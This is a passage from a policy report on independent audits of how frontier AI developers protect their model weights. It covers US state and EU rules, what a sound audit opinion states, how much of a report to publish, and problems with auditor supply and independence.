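| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Certified verifiers by January 2028 | No separate standard; verifiers can check compliance with state law | Certification and a public register of auditors |
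| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | General internal controls | An outside auditor, but no legal force |
| NIST control overlays | Drafts planned from late 2025 | A selection of security controls for AI systems | Voluntary |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Under the code's security commitments, each signatory defines which attackers its protections should stop, including insiders and outside groups other than states. An auditor can test whether the protections meet that goal, much as they would test a claim to meet a RAND level. The code's eighth commitment requires signatories to decide who will assess whether their risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that the company may use its own staff,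 outsiders or both for this assessment.

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a developer's published framework must cover the transfer of weights by insiders as well as outsiders, and that the developer must update it at least once a year. The law's phrase "unreleased model weights" could mean any weights the company has never published, including those of a model on sale to customers, or only the weights of models it hasn't launched. The broader reading makes more sense, because a theft does as much damage after the launch as before it. An auditor should ask which reading the company follows.

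New York's law resembles California's. Both require cybersecurity safeguards, published frameworks and incident reports, among other duties, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the New York law's starting date.

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The bill requires the state to certify organisations that can verify AI models. AB 1405, which he signed the same day, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the bill's sponsor calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the country.

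The value of certification will depend on what the verifiers check. *SB 813*, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, distinguished an audit of compliance with state law from an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". An audit of compliance with SB 53 could establish that a developer published a policy, but a weak policy might pass. Verifiers would need an outside standard, such as RAND's levels, to judge whether the policy was strong enough.

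The federal measures are voluntary. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NIST, the US standards agency, is preparing control overlays for AI systems, based on the same catalogue as the draft SL5 standard. Companies don't have to adopt the overlays, but an auditor can use them as criteria if the company agrees.

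### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require developers to hire an auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

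The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets sensible basic rules for audits. The auditor must have relevant experience and access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls, disclose conflicts of interest, and include the lead auditor's signature.

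The audit checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on its safety framework, but the company writes that framework. A company that promised to keep out only amateur thieves could pass even if a criminal gang stole the weights. The auditor therefore still has to check whether security meets the level that the model's abilities require.

The law also makes a theft of weights a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovers a stolen copy that has not yet harmed anyone therefore has no duty under that clause to report it within the usual 72 hours, although early warning would be most useful then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the definitions closely follow those of California and New York, so an auditor should look for the same gap there.

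The fines are low for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An AAL-2 audit might cost about as much as the first fine, so a company that cared only about money would have little reason to pay for a good one. Most companies will probably comply anyway, since a lawsuit by the state's attorney general would hurt their reputation far more than the fine would.

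### What a sound opinion says

An audit opinion should let a reader who wasn't there work out what it covers and how far to trust it. It needs to state:

- the scope, including anything the auditor left out and why
- the criteria, in a named version
- the period that the evidence covers
- the evidence the auditor saw, and any that someone refused to provide
- the conclusion and the level of confidence in it
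- the findings that remain open, and what would make the opinion lapse

Imagine two auditors reporting on the earlier hypothetical company, which listed four copies of its weights and turned out to have six. One writes:

> We reviewed how the company protects its model weights and found its controls robust and broadly in line with industry practice. We also found some areas for improvement, which management is addressing.

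The other writes:

> We examined who could read or copy the weights of one model between 1 March and 29 May 2027, using RAND's 2024 measures for SL3 as our criteria. We did not test buildings, limits on outgoing data or other models. The company does not meet the criteria. It listed four copies of the weights, and we found two more. One was a backup that 61 accounts could open and that an automated job read in full without approval. We traced that read to a test cluster and found no evidence of theft. Three of the listed copies met the criteria. A cloud partner declined to give us its logs, so we reach no conclusion about the copy it holds. We have moderate confidence in these findings. We read 90 days of logs, scanned the company's storage and tried to copy the weights ourselves, but we assumed that nobody had altered the logs. The backup remains open, and we have not finished checking the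 test cluster. This opinion lapses if the company moves or copies the weights again.

A lawyer could defend the short opinion, since the company passed on three copies and may well be fixing the rest. But a board that read only that opinion would not learn that the company had lost track of its own weights. The longer opinion gives the board two jobs to do at once, closing the backup and getting the partner's logs.

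If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The company should also be able to correct factual errors in a draft, but its objections should be recorded so that readers can see whether the auditor changed a conclusion under pressure.

### What to publish

The longer opinion could be useful to a thief as well as to the board. The usual remedy is to give the full report to the board, senior executives and sometimes regulators, and to publish a summary. Brundage and colleagues want the summary to state the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions, and they want the auditor to confirm that it is fair. In the example, the public could learn that the company failed because it had not listed every copy of the weights, without learning where the backup was or which accounts could open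 it. The company should secure the backup before publishing even that much, because the news could prompt thieves to look for other unlisted copies.

Illinois requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Auditors should therefore tell the developer about an urgent security flaw as soon as they find it, so that repairs can start before the final report. The developer chooses the redactions but must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows.

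State officials who ask for access also receive a redacted report. This protects the company if someone hacks the state's computers, but it makes it harder for the regulator to judge whether a redaction protects a secret or just hides something embarrassing. A better rule would let a few cleared officials read the full report on the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disputes about what to remove.

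Thieves could also target the auditor's notes. Illinois lets developers forbid auditors to copy or remove material, and restrict their note-taking. These limits may be reasonable for notes that map the routes to the weights, but another auditor can't check the conclusions if nobody kept the evidence. A developer can protect the notes and still let others check the audit if the auditor's working papers stay in a locked system on its premises and the auditor takes away a digital fingerprint of them, which would reveal any later change.

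Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually help, because they let a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. In principle, a company could prove, without publishing its access log, that every recorded read of the weights had two approvals. Brundage and colleagues say such methods still need too much computing for practical use at scale. A proof about a log also can't show that the log is complete.

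### Too few auditors, too few clients and too many changes

Sceptics doubt that enough people can do this work. Few specialists understand both AI and auditing, and many of these specialists own shares in AI companies. Auditors may also turn down the riskiest developers for fear of being sued by a company over a damaging report. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics, letting specialist firms work under a lead auditor, and giving limited legal protection to auditors who follow good practice. They would bar the lead auditor from owning shares in the company and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

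The shortage is less serious for weight security than for tests of dangerous abilities. Ordinary security auditors already know how to check access rights, logs and incident response, and Gomez and colleagues expect most of those skills to transfer. Meserole told Congress that new AI capabilities don't require entirely new security practices. An audit still needs a machine learning specialist for a few jobs, such as checking whether an approved research function could leak the weights, but one specialist could serve several teams.

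Dependence on clients is harder to fix because there are so few potential clients. Rules in other industries commonly treat an auditor's independence as at risk when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A firm that audited only these six, for equal fees, would get nearly 17 per cent of its income from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15 per cent, so a specialist firm may have to find other work or accept a weaker rule.

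The Illinois ban on fees that depend on results doesn't remove this pressure, since an auditor can still lose next year's contract. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and charge the developer. Illinois already plans to divide the cost of running its law among developers, so it could pay for audits in a similar way. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to inspect the auditors themselves, modelled on the board Congress created to oversee the auditors of US public companies after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The new body would take time to set up, but it could catch an auditor who kept giving lenient opinions.

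An auditor can check some things less often than others, because not everything changes as fast as the list of copies. This addresses the remaining complaint, that an annual audit can't keep up with new models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models came out about every 110 days, so one annual audit might have to cover three releases. The auditor can inspect buildings annually, repeat some checks whenever the company trains or releases a model, and use software to compare the list of copies with the company's storage every day. If an unapproved copy appears, the part of the audit opinion that covers copies should lapse until someone has investigated.

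Daily monitoring costs more, and it creates another system that thieves can attack and somebody has to audit. Gomez and colleagues mention the worry that each checking tool could need another to check it, without end. In practice, an auditor can avoid this by repeating the planted-file test that checks the company's own scans.
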